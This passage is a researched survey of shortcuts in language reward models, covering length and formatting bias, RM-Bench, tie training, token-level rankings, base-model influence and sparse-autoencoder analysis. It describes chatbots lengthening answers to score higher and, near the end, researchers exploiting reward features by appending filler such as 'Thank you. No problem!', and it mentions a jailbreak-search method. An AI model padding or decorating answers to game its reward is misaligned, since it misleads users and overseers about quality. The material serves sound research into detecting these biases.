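Their best version trained first on scores for text match and sound quality, and then for only 1,000 steps on users' preferences. Excluding ties, listeners chose it over the original generator 87% of the time and over the version trained only on those two scores 66% of the time. This suggests more strongly than the ablation did that the preference model had learned something useful beyond the two scores. The final stage also raised the sound-quality score slightly, so part of that version's advantage may have come from cleaner sound.

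## Language reward models that favour length and formatting

Chatbots usually write longer answers after developers train them to score highly on a reward model. Researchers had noticed this by 2023 but mostly dismissed it as a side effect of the training algorithm. The longer answers might be more informative, or the reward model might just give higher scores to longer text. Length is easy to count and change, so this shortcut is easier to study than most shortcuts in music.

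### How much of the improvement was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two explanations with three datasets of paired answers. In WebGPT, people chose between answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, following instructions to be helpful in one and unhelpful in the other. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, then trained a small Llama language model to write answers that the reward model would score more highly.

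They then grouped the answers from before and after this training by length, in ranges of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). If the average score rises within a group, longer answers can't be the main reason for that rise.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the score gain found within length groups | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
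| Reward model's pairwise accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. The 2% that did not is a rough estimate, because few answers from before the training were as long as those from after it. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share that did not come from longer answers was 15%. On Stack, the answers were already close to the length limit, so the language model had less to gain by writing more.

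The WebGPT reward model's scores depended on length far more than its training labels did. People preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. This can happen when a model can learn little else from its data. A model that only counted words would have a perfect correlation with length and an accuracy of 55.7%, 6 points below the reward model's actual accuracy. Singhal and colleagues also found that the reward models' confidence stayed low on most training pairs. When their confidence was high, they usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not that was correct.

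### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a target length, between 120 and 250 tokens. A set of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's language models, compared the results with answers from before the training:

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
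| Training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Training on length alone, without the KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Picking the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training on length did about as well as training on the learned reward. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may favour length too, but the annotators did not judge by length alone. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than training on length did, and the annotators liked it no more than the original answers.

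Training on length must have changed something else as well. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the language model had to be more descriptive to reach the target length. The experiment shows that these reward models were no more useful than a target length, at least by this measure. But if the language model did become more descriptive, the experiment doesn't show that only length mattered to the annotators.

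Singhal and colleagues also removed training pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, this eliminated the correlation between score and length. A language model trained on the new reward wrote answers of only 148 tokens and beat the ordinary version in 57% of comparisons, so the upvotes contained useful information beyond length. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed, which suggests that balancing the data isn't always enough.

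### Lists, bold text and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested formatting more directly. They collected answers that contained a pattern such as bold text, removed the pattern, and left the rest alone. The table shows how often each model favoured the version with the pattern, over 200 pairs per pattern and with ties counted as half:

| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
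|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |

All four reward models favoured bold text, but they differed on emojis and links. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several known biases. The retraining didn't target formatting, and the bias towards lists got worse.

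Zhang and colleagues say that an unbiased model should score close to 50%. That is right only if readers have no preference either, and nobody showed these edited pairs to people. The available evidence comes from votes on a public website, where the preferred answers were longer (192 words against 160) and more often contained bold text and lists. But chatbots that use more bold text may also write better answers, so these votes do not measure the effect of bold text.

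A reward model can acquire such a bias from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with bold text or lists from a training set of about 70,000 pairs, and the resulting reward model favoured bold text 57.5% of the time. They then added pairs in which the two answers differed only in bold text and the bold one always won, so the reward model could fit these labels only by giving weight to bold text. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, roughly 500 pairs, it favoured bold text 88% of the time.

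### Setting substance against style

The edited pairs contain equally good answers, so they do not show whether formatting can outweigh a difference in quality. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a right answer and a wrong one, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text.

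Comparing every right answer with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "normal" comparisons, both answers have the same style. In the three "easy" ones, the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in the three "hard" ones, the wrong answer does.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
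| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average score among nearly 40 models, but it did slightly worse than guessing when the wrong answer looked more elaborate. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did best when the right answer was plainer.

In the general-knowledge prompts, the concise answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones more than 350. A reader might learn more from a long answer with one false sentence than from a very short correct one, which could justify a reward model's preference for the long answer. This justification is much weaker for mathematics, where a wrong result usually makes a solution useless. Skywork's hard accuracy on mathematics was only 28.4%.

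All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *AdaJudge* (2026) tests a newer reward-model design on it.

### Evidence from newer reward models

Simple cues help predict people's choices. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models as reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They scored the models by ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating preferred from rejected answers. With only the text, every model scored below 0.74. When they also supplied the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt, the best model reached 0.84.

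No single measure had much effect alone, so length does not explain this improvement. The dataset covers harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so the raters were also judging toxicity and refusals. The result suggests that these models had missed useful information in the text, but not that they used a shortcut.

The way a reward model computes its score also affects which cues it relies on. An explicit reward model adds a small output layer to a language model and trains it to produce a score. An implicit reward model uses the language model's own probabilities. For an answer y to a prompt x, its score is

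β × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π is the language model being trained, π₀ is a copy from before the training, and β is a constant. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way to train chatbots on preference pairs without a separate reward model, puts this score into the Bradley–Terry loss.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models from six language models on the same data. The implicit models generally did worse on ordinary held-out answers and on paraphrased or translated ones. On mathematics and code, which differed from the training data in subject, they did as well or better. Razin and colleagues explain that training an implicit model raises the probability of particular words, so the score of a paraphrased good answer may not rise, or may even fall, because it uses different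 words.

Liu and colleagues trained both kinds of model on each of four datasets and found that the implicit models scored 2 to 5 points higher on RM-Bench. The two findings may be compatible, since mathematics and code make up more than half of that benchmark. But Liu and colleagues used only one family of language models, so the choice of model could also explain the difference.

### Finding cues without a list of suspects

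Length and bold text were obvious shortcuts to check for, but *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a program that looks for shortcuts nobody has specified in advance. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. The program keeps only the patterns that predict the labels in two separate parts of the data. To test a trained classifier, it then edits a pattern out of the text and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

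The last step matters because a model may ignore a strong cue. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a pattern raised the odds of one label tenfold but did not measurably affect either of the two networks that Ravuru and Srivastava tested.

The search also covered RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, one category at a time. It found length and formatting cues in several categories, including Markdown headings in the category for factual questions. None of 95 candidate patterns passed in the category for precise instructions. The strongest cue was an apologetic refusal in the safety category, but this is hardly a shortcut, because refusing a harmful request is usually the right response.

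Ravuru and Srivastava found these cues in the data but did not test any reward model on them. In the Focus category, length and formatting were mostly signs of a rejected answer. A reward model that favoured long answers would do badly there, while one that penalised them could do well without judging the content.

### Why training gives weight to length

A two-feature model shows when a reward model will use length. Let an answer's score be s = a × q + b × l, where q is the model's estimate of the answer's quality and l is the answer's length. For each training pair, let Δq and Δl be the preferred answer's values minus the rejected answer's. The Bradley–Terry loss is then −log sigmoid(aΔq + bΔl).

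When a and b are both zero, the first training step changes b in proportion to the average of Δl. If preferred answers are longer on average, length gains weight immediately. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out whether it keeps this weight. They assume that score differences d are small, so that each pair pushes the weights by approximately (1/2 − d/4) times its feature differences. The pushes cancel out on average when

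a × V_q + b × C = 2 × M_q and a × C + b × V_l = 2 × M_l.

Here M_q and M_l are the averages of Δq and Δl, V_q and V_l are the averages of their squares, and C is the average of their product. Solving for b gives

b = 2 × (V_q × M_l − C × M_q) / (V_q × V_l − C²).

The denominator is positive, so length gets a positive weight when M_l is greater than (C / V_q) × M_q, which means that preferred answers are longer by more than their better quality would predict.

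Suppose V_q = V_l = 1, C = 0.5, M_q = 0.2 and M_l = 0.1. The preferred answers are longer on average, and length is correlated with quality. But the weight on length, b, is 0 and the weight on quality, a, is 0.4, because quality fully accounts for the extra length. Moya and colleagues treat a nonzero weight on length as the general case, but the correlation with length does no harm if raters choose only by quality and the model can measure quality perfectly.

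Real reward models measure quality with errors. If random errors double V_q to 2 and the other averages stay the same, a falls to 0.17 and b rises to 0.11. Length now helps because it provides information about quality that the model failed to get from the content. Genre could have helped SongEval in a similar way.

The model can now score a worse answer higher because it is longer. For example, if answer A is better by 0.5 and answer B is longer by 1, A's score minus B's is 0.17 × 0.5 − 0.11 × 1, or about −0.03.

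Length can also gain weight because raters like it. Suppose the model again measures quality perfectly, but M_l is 0.2 instead of 0.1. Then a and b are both 0.27. The weight on length now reflects a real preference, but nothing in the trained model would distinguish it from a shortcut.

More data of the same kind doesn't change these averages, so it cannot remove the weight. Moya and colleagues confirmed this with a small neural network. When they reversed the relationship between the irrelevant features and quality, the network's accuracy was about 25%, and increasing the training data from 2,000 pairs to 128,000 did not improve this.

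### Reducing the weight with tied pairs

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant features. They pick the winner of each tie at random and train as usual.

Suppose two answers are equally good and the label for which is better is random, but the model scores the longer one 1 point higher. The loss is 0.31 if the label favours the longer answer and 1.31 if it favours the shorter one, which averages 0.81. If the model scored both answers equally, the loss would be 0.69 whichever answer the label favoured. Training therefore pushes the two scores together, and since the answers have the same quality, it can only do this by reducing the weight on length.

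In the example with errors in measured quality, suppose that one pair in five is a tie and that the average squared length difference in the ties is 4. The ties have no effect on M_q, M_l, V_q or C, but they raise the effective value of V_l from 1 to 1 + (0.2 / 0.8) × 4 = 2. The weight on length falls from 0.11 to 0.05 and the weight on quality rises from 0.17 to 0.19, so the better answer A now beats the longer answer B.

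Moya and colleagues tested this on a small Llama model that recommended one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. In training, other details, such as the building's age and lobby size, correlated almost perfectly with quality but had no effect on it.

| Training data | Details still track quality | Details unrelated to quality | Details track quality in reverse |
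|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in these details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in these details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so the larger improvement from the second kind came from the contrast between the hotels. The last model did better with reversed details than with unrelated ones. This can happen if a model gives the details only a small weight, because reversed details then shrink every score difference without changing the winner, while unrelated ones can overturn close comparisons.

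In the later paper *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show that a tie's effect on training is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the model's two scores. This factor is about 0.10 when m is 0.2, 0.76 when m is 2, and zero when the model already scores the two equally. They therefore choose the ties with the largest score differences. With 500 ties and reversed cues, this raised accuracy on a similar hotel task to 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for ties chosen at random. When the misleading cue was the number of emojis in a chatbot's answer, accuracy was 68.4% with the selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

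These tasks let the researchers create near-perfect ties by changing only irrelevant details. With ordinary answers, someone has to judge which are equally good, and some judgements will be wrong. Choosing the pairs with the largest score differences could then be risky, because it would also pick out pairs in which one answer really is better.

Imperfect ties may cause other problems. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO training made translation and summarisation worse. Versions of DPO that treat a tie as a separate outcome avoided this. These results may differ from the hotel results because ordinary ties often involve two answers with different strengths. Random labels on such pairs would reduce the weight on those strengths too.

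The need for good judgement also came up in replies to *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the hotel paper. One reader asked how the method could help when human judges confuse answers that look good with answers that are good. The researchers replied that if developers can only get a more careful judgement of how good an answer looks, ties based on that judgement will reduce the weight on superficial appeal but can't do more than that.

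### When readers want the longer answer

Developers can use tie training without listing the irrelevant features, but someone has to decide whether a longer answer is better or only longer. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be legitimate to reward when it adds information, so a correlation between score and length is not in itself an error. Comparing answers of equal length can also mislead, because it removes the benefit of useful detail along with that of padding.

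A better test would change length and information separately. For each question, researchers could write a short correct answer, a longer version with more useful detail, and an equally long version that adds words but no information. If a reward model scored both longer versions equally far above the short one, it would be responding to length. If it raised its score only for the useful detail, its correlation with length would be harmless.

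Readers should compare the same versions without seeing the scores. If they preferred the short answer to the padded one but the reward model did not score it higher, the model would be using a shortcut. If they preferred the padded answer too, the model would be reflecting its raters' preference, and developers would have to decide whether to train a chatbot on it.

The same approach works for formatting. Researchers could bold the key terms in one version of an answer and the same number of randomly chosen words in another. A reader who skims might like both, so the test should give people enough time to read and then check what they understood.

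## The highest- and lowest-scoring words of ten language reward models

Comparing the best and worst examples can also expose cues that nobody suspected, but the DeepDrummer comparison covered only ten loops. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used a question that calls for a one-word answer and scored every token in each reward model's vocabulary as the answer.

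### Every possible one-token answer

The main question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One variant replaced "greatest" with "best" and another with "worst". The ten open reward models came from the leaderboard of the original RewardBench in January 2025. Four are based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama's about 128,000, including words in many languages, word fragments, emojis and pieces of code.

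These are some of the extremes for "greatest":

| Reward model | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "Wonder", "HOPE" | "Hitler", "murderers", words for rape, racial and homophobic slurs |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION", "imagination" | ".assertFalse", "homosexuals", "jihadists", ".startswith" |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | "LIFE", "LOVE", "disputed", "opinion", "imagination" | "opioids", "cigarettes", "Venezuela", "Crimea" |

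"Sonder" is a word that a writer coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

Christian and colleagues suggest that the first model's lowest tokens reflect training for harmlessness and the code at the bottom of the second model's list reflects training for helpfulness. But the two models have the same developer, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, reports that both were trained on the same preference data. Part of the contrast comes from the models' different vocabularies. Among the tokens that Gemma and Llama share, the second model's lowest twenty include "murderers", "shootings" and "slaves" alongside bits of code.

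### How much the models disagree

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors repeatedly choose between two things that have Wikipedia pages. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices among 7,530 items. The researchers had each reward model score the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

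The Kendall correlation measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users. Ignoring ties, this means two models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way, and a model and the users about 65%. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first. The other five each ranked a different item first, including "Compassion", "Imagination", "Sports bra" and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

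The low agreement with people comes partly from flaws in the comparison. The website's users saw pictures, answered the vaguer question "Which do you rank higher?", and were not a representative sample. The disagreement between models is harder to explain this way, because all ten were given the same question and did well on the same benchmark.

Models with the same base model ranked the tokens more similarly. According to the follow-up, the base model alone accounts for 27% of the variation in similarity, but in the original analysis, closeness on the leaderboard explained far more, and adding the base model helped only slightly. Ten models are too few to separate these influences. Models with the same base also tended to be close on the leaderboard, where the three large Gemma models ranked 2, 3 and 5, and all six Llama models ranked between 10 and 20.

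### Asking for the best and the worst

In all ten models, most tokens got low scores and a few got much higher ones. Using a list of words that experts had rated for sentiment from −5 to 5, Christian and colleagues also found that scores changed faster with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. This was true of eight of the ten models with "greatest" and nine with "best".

With "worst", negative words scored higher, and five of the ten models were more sensitive to differences among those words. Christian and colleagues compare this to framing effects in people, who pay more attention to good features when choosing a holiday and to bad ones when deciding which holiday to cancel.

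A sensible scorer would probably show the same asymmetry. Most tokens make no sense as answers, so most should score low. "Murder" and "annoyance" are both wrong answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so there is little reason to score them differently, whereas "love" is a much better answer than "okay".

Christian and colleagues worry that reward models may be too insensitive at the negative end to steer chatbots away from harm. Their human data offer only weak support for this. The models' correlation with people's rankings was 0.19 for the 100 items people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest, but the correlation between unrelated rankings of 100 items varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

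Changing the question is also a perturbation test, and it shows that the models' scores depend on how the answer relates to the question. A model that only recognised pleasant words would have put "love" at the top for "worst" too, and these models mostly did not.

Comparing the two questions can also separate properties that a single ranking mixes. Suppose the score for word w in answer to question q is

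s(q, w) = g(w) + f(q, w),

where g is what the model rewards in any answer and f is how well the word fits the question. Subtracting the score for "worst" from the score for "best" cancels g. For GRM-Llama3-8B, the highest differences belonged to "pizza", "laughing", "laughter", "happiness" and "bacon", and the lowest to "death" and "cancer". Adding the two scores instead brings out g, and this model's highest sums belonged to "EXISTS", "subjective", "opinions", "recursion" and "Belgium". "Subjective" is a reasonable reply to either question. "Belgium" is not, and its score shows how strange a reward model's response to a single token can be.

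### Higher scores for common words

Christian and colleagues then tested whether common words get higher scores. They took word frequencies from a large collection of written and spoken British English and fitted a straight line to the scores:

score = a + b × log(frequency) + c × sentiment.

A positive b means that, of two words with the same sentiment, the more common one tends to score higher. They fitted the line with and without the sentiment term. The table gives the number of models, out of ten, with a significantly positive b:

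| Question | Frequency alone | With sentiment included |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Sentiment matters because positive words are generally more common in English. Suppose that each unit of log frequency by itself adds 0.10 to the score, and that average sentiment rises by 0.1 with each unit of log frequency. If each unit of sentiment adds 0.5 to the score for "best" and subtracts 0.5 for "worst", a line fitted without sentiment would have a slope of 0.15 for "best" and 0.05 for "worst". Including sentiment would correct both to 0.10. As this predicts, the counts in the table fall for "best" and "greatest" and rise for "worst" when sentiment is included.

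The results for "worst" are the best evidence of a frequency effect, because the positivity of common words should have lowered that slope. For "best", sentiment seems to explain most of the apparent effect. The second analysis probably used far fewer words, since many words have no sentiment rating, and this alone would make some slopes lose significance. Counts of significant slopes don't measure the size of the effect, which can't be overwhelming if rare words like "felicity" and "sonder" are near the top of one list.

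Word frequency is a low-level feature because anyone can look it up in a table without reading the question. Whether it is a shortcut depends on whether the raters also prefer common words. People tend to like what is familiar, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect, and Christian and colleagues use the term for their finding. The five items that EloEverything's users ranked highest were "Universe", "Water", "Information", "Knowledge" and "Love", all common words. Fitting the same line to the human rankings would show whether people favour common words as much as the reward models do.

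### What a complete ranking settles

The top and bottom of DeepDrummer's ranking depended on which loops the system generated and which of those its critics' searches selected. A complete ranking of tokens removes both problems, because no better-scoring token can be missing from it. Researchers can also fit trends to the whole list instead of interpreting a few extremes.

However, the list includes every token but not every word, because tokenizers usually split rare words into several tokens. Testing single tokens therefore leaves out most of the rarest words, which matter for the frequency effect.

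The highest- and lowest-scoring words still combine several properties. "LOVE", for example, is positive, common, short and in capitals. But a complete list contains some natural controls, such as the same word with different capitalisation. GRM-Gemma2-2B gave "LOVE" 4.59 and "Love" 4.28, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means a 58% chance of "LOVE" being preferred. It scored "WONDER" below "Wonder", however, so it doesn't consistently favour capitals. Christian and colleagues say that this model put emotional content ahead of grammar, because it scored "miraculous" above "miracle". The difference was only 0.016, which would make the chance of either being preferred almost 50%, so grammar seems to have had little effect on the scores here.

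The low scores for groups of people are a more serious example. EloEverything's users ranked "Black people" about 203rd of the 7,530 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that the names of minority groups appear more often in the rejected answers of safety training data. The models would then learn to predict rejection from the name, even when raters objected only to the insult around it.

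That is plausible, but they did not check the training data. When they added the scores for "best" and "worst", GRM-Gemma2-2B's lowest tokens included "Germans", "Whites" and "Asians" as well as "Jews" and "Africans". The model may therefore give a low score to almost any group named as an answer to such questions, as it should when the question asks for the "worst thing ever".

Most single tokens are also very unlike the answers in the training data, which are usually sentences or paragraphs long. A reward model's score for half a word or a piece of code may reveal as little about its normal behaviour as scores for pure tones do about TuneJury's.

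### Searching for longer answers

Scoring every three-token answer would mean computing more than a quadrillion scores, so Christian and colleagues searched for answers with extreme scores using Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method designed to find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training. The method starts from a string such as "x x x", uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would change the score most, and repeats with the improved string, keeping the number of tokens the same.

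GRM-Gemma2-2B gave the word "LOVE" a score of 4.59 on its own and 9.05 between two pairs of asterisks, which mark bold text. If both scores are on the same scale, the model would prefer the version with asterisks with 99% probability. This agrees with the preference for bold text in other reward models, and the comparison is cleaner than most because the word is the same.

Other results matched the one-token rankings. Strings of code scored very low for both "best" and "worst", and replies that called the question subjective scored high for both. One of those replies came from a search that started with a sentence calling the question subjective, but another came from a search that started with a row of x's.

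In the follow-up, Christian and colleagues call these results preliminary evidence that the one-token findings hold for longer answers. The evidence is limited because a search brings back the selection problem that the complete ranking solved, and many of the strings it found are ungrammatical. The searches also did not test the frequency effect.

### What the base model contributes

The follow-up looked for the source of the difference between "love" and "freedom". It used 54 versions of the question and psychology word lists for agency (individual goals) and communion (relationships). With positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. With negative questions, the pattern reversed. On average, the ten highest tokens included five communion words and no agency words for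 the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the language models from which developers had built the reward models, even before any training on instructions or preferences. To compare two language models, they gave each token the score

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is its probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The first factor stops irrelevant tokens from dominating. If a token's probability is one in a trillion under one model and one in a billion under the other, the difference in logarithms is large (6.9), but neither model would ever write it. For small versions of the two models, "Freedom" came first of about 85,500 tokens and "Love" second to last.

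They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then persisted. More preference data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 pairs seemed enough to remove most of it. A third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training.

These experiments suggest that what a preference model responds to may come partly from its base model, as well as from the ratings and the shortcuts in them. Few rated answers bear on whether love is greater than freedom, so training leaves much of the base model's leaning in place. DeepDrummer's critics started from random parameters, so they had no such leaning to inherit.

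The effect may usually be smaller than in the best-known example, the "love" and "freedom" models in the table above. Both are GRMs, whose training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write. Christian and colleagues found a large gap between GRMs even after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs, and suggest the method may be the reason.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, reached a similar conclusion about chatbots. The base model and its original training data had more persistent effects on how the chatbots traded off values such as politeness than the feedback dataset or training method did.

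### Evidence from full-length answers

The base model also influences how reward models score ordinary answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank answers written by their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even after the models are separated by training data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them newer than Christian and colleagues' ten, and found that they reward or penalise answers for resembling a particular language model's style. Length can now count for or against an answer too, since several of the newer models penalise long answers.

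A related experiment suggests that predictability is part of the explanation. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that language models prompted to act as judges favoured answers from their own model family. On average, the judges gave each token of those answers about twice the probability they gave to tokens of other families' answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured favouritism by 61%, though the study does not establish whether predictability caused the favouritism.

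Predictability differs from word frequency because a rare word can be easy to predict in context. The frequency effect therefore remains untested in full-length answers. Researchers could test it by replacing common words in an answer with rarer synonyms, then asking readers whether the two versions are equally good.

Such a test would need the readers, because the ratings themselves may favour familiar text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work that found this tendency in human preference data and attributed some of the sameness in chatbots' writing to it. In the paper's own experiments, though, training after the base model stage made models write more predictably but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges. If reward models behave the same way, much of their preference for familiar text may come from the base model rather than the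 ratings.

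## Looking inside language reward models for the features they use

Researchers can also record a reward model's internal activity while it scores an answer, look for features in that activity, and change one directly without rewriting the answer. This helps when a property is hard to edit in the text without changing others.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A language reward model represents each token as a list of numbers, h, which every layer updates. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the list has 4,096 numbers. An output layer converts the last token's final list into a score. The individual numbers are often hard to interpret, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite h as a few active features:

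1. Run many answers through the reward model and record h at one layer.
2. Compute the features with an encoder, z = ReLU(W h + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. There are usually several times as many features as numbers in h.
3. Rebuild the activity with a decoder, ĥ = c + Σ z_j d_j, where d_j is a list of numbers that belongs to feature j.
4. Adjust both parts to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_j.

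The first term of this loss rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity. Suppose the decoder can build a common pattern of activity from 3 units of one feature and 4 units of another at right angles to the first. The penalty is then 7λ. A single feature that points in the combined direction needs only 5 units, so the penalty is 5λ. Training therefore tends to give a common pattern its own feature.

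This loss does not include the reward model's score, so a common pattern may get a feature even if it hardly affects the score. *IR³* (2026) adds a term that penalises reconstruction errors in the direction that changes the score.

To name a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most, and a person or a language model guesses what those texts have in common. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a standard check, in which a language model uses the proposed name to predict which new texts will activate the feature. A good result means that the name describes when the feature is active, but the check doesn't measure the feature's effect on the score.

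A feature's name can also miss an obvious pattern in what activates it. In *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model described one feature as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", but in every example the paper prints, the feature was active on the asterisks that mark bold text.

### Switching features off and up

To test a feature's effect, researchers can replace h with

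h' = h + (k − 1) × z_j d_j

and let the remaining layers compute a new score. Setting k to 0 switches the feature off, and setting it to 2 doubles it.

Many studies edit the reconstruction ĥ instead, which also discards whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Sun and colleagues found that reconstruction alone moved scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points in the ten layers where reconstruction worked best. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1.14-point shift turns an even choice into a 76% preference. The error matters less if it shifts both answers' scores equally, but a fair test should still compare the edited score with that of an unedited reconstruction.

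Sun and colleagues used this method to reduce the bias towards formatting. They wrote 500 pairs of answers that differed only in Markdown, chose the ten features that responded to it most strongly and consistently, and switched them off in six reward models. The models' scores had evidently depended on these features, because accuracy on RM-Bench changed. It rose by an average of 7.3 points when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, but fell by 5.1 points when the right answer did and by 1.0 when the styles matched.

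Reward models differ in how much they depend on a given feature. When Sun and colleagues took the ten features they found in a Skywork model and switched them off in the Tulu reward model, Tulu's accuracy on the easy comparisons fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. Both models are based on Llama and represent formatting similarly, but Tulu's scores seem to rely on formatting much more than Skywork's do.

### Information that the score does not use

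A feature that researchers can read from a network's activity may have no effect on its output. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, one for accuracy and one for politeness, and the network's score for an answer is equal to the accuracy number. A probe, which is a classifier trained on the activity, could identify polite answers perfectly, even though making an answer more polite would not change its score.

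*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) found that, in two reward models, a part of the network with a large direct contribution to the score did not tend to have a large effect on it when changed. The network's final activity is the sum of the outputs of all its parts, and the last step is linear, so the score splits exactly into one contribution from each part. Nadaf compared these contributions with the effect of swapping each part's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other.

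Removing a part of the model that adds to the score can leave the score unchanged, because later parts depend on earlier ones. If one part adds 2 points and this causes a later part to subtract 2, removing the first part removes both contributions. Nadaf suggests that reward models have many such redundant routes.

Features that separate good answers from bad ones may also track something simpler than quality. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) studied a language model's activity on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions to reasoning problems. Some features separated the two groups clearly, but so did a classifier that used only the words. The main difference seemed to be whether the solution was complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions, compared with 69% of the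 low-reward ones. The activity did not come from a reward model, but it would be easy to mistake completeness for quality when studying one.

### An open preference model in 2024

In 2024, researchers trained autoencoders on six layers of an open preference model with about 7 billion parameters. They examined the 2,000 answer pairs with the largest score differences. Testing all 32,000 or so features in a layer would have been slow, so they used gradients to pick the 300 that seemed most important and switched those off one at a time.

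Features for "I don't know", repeated text and web addresses lowered the reward model's score. Features for exchanges of thanks and for admitting that the user was right raised it. The researchers then wrote answers to exploit these features. For example, adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score.

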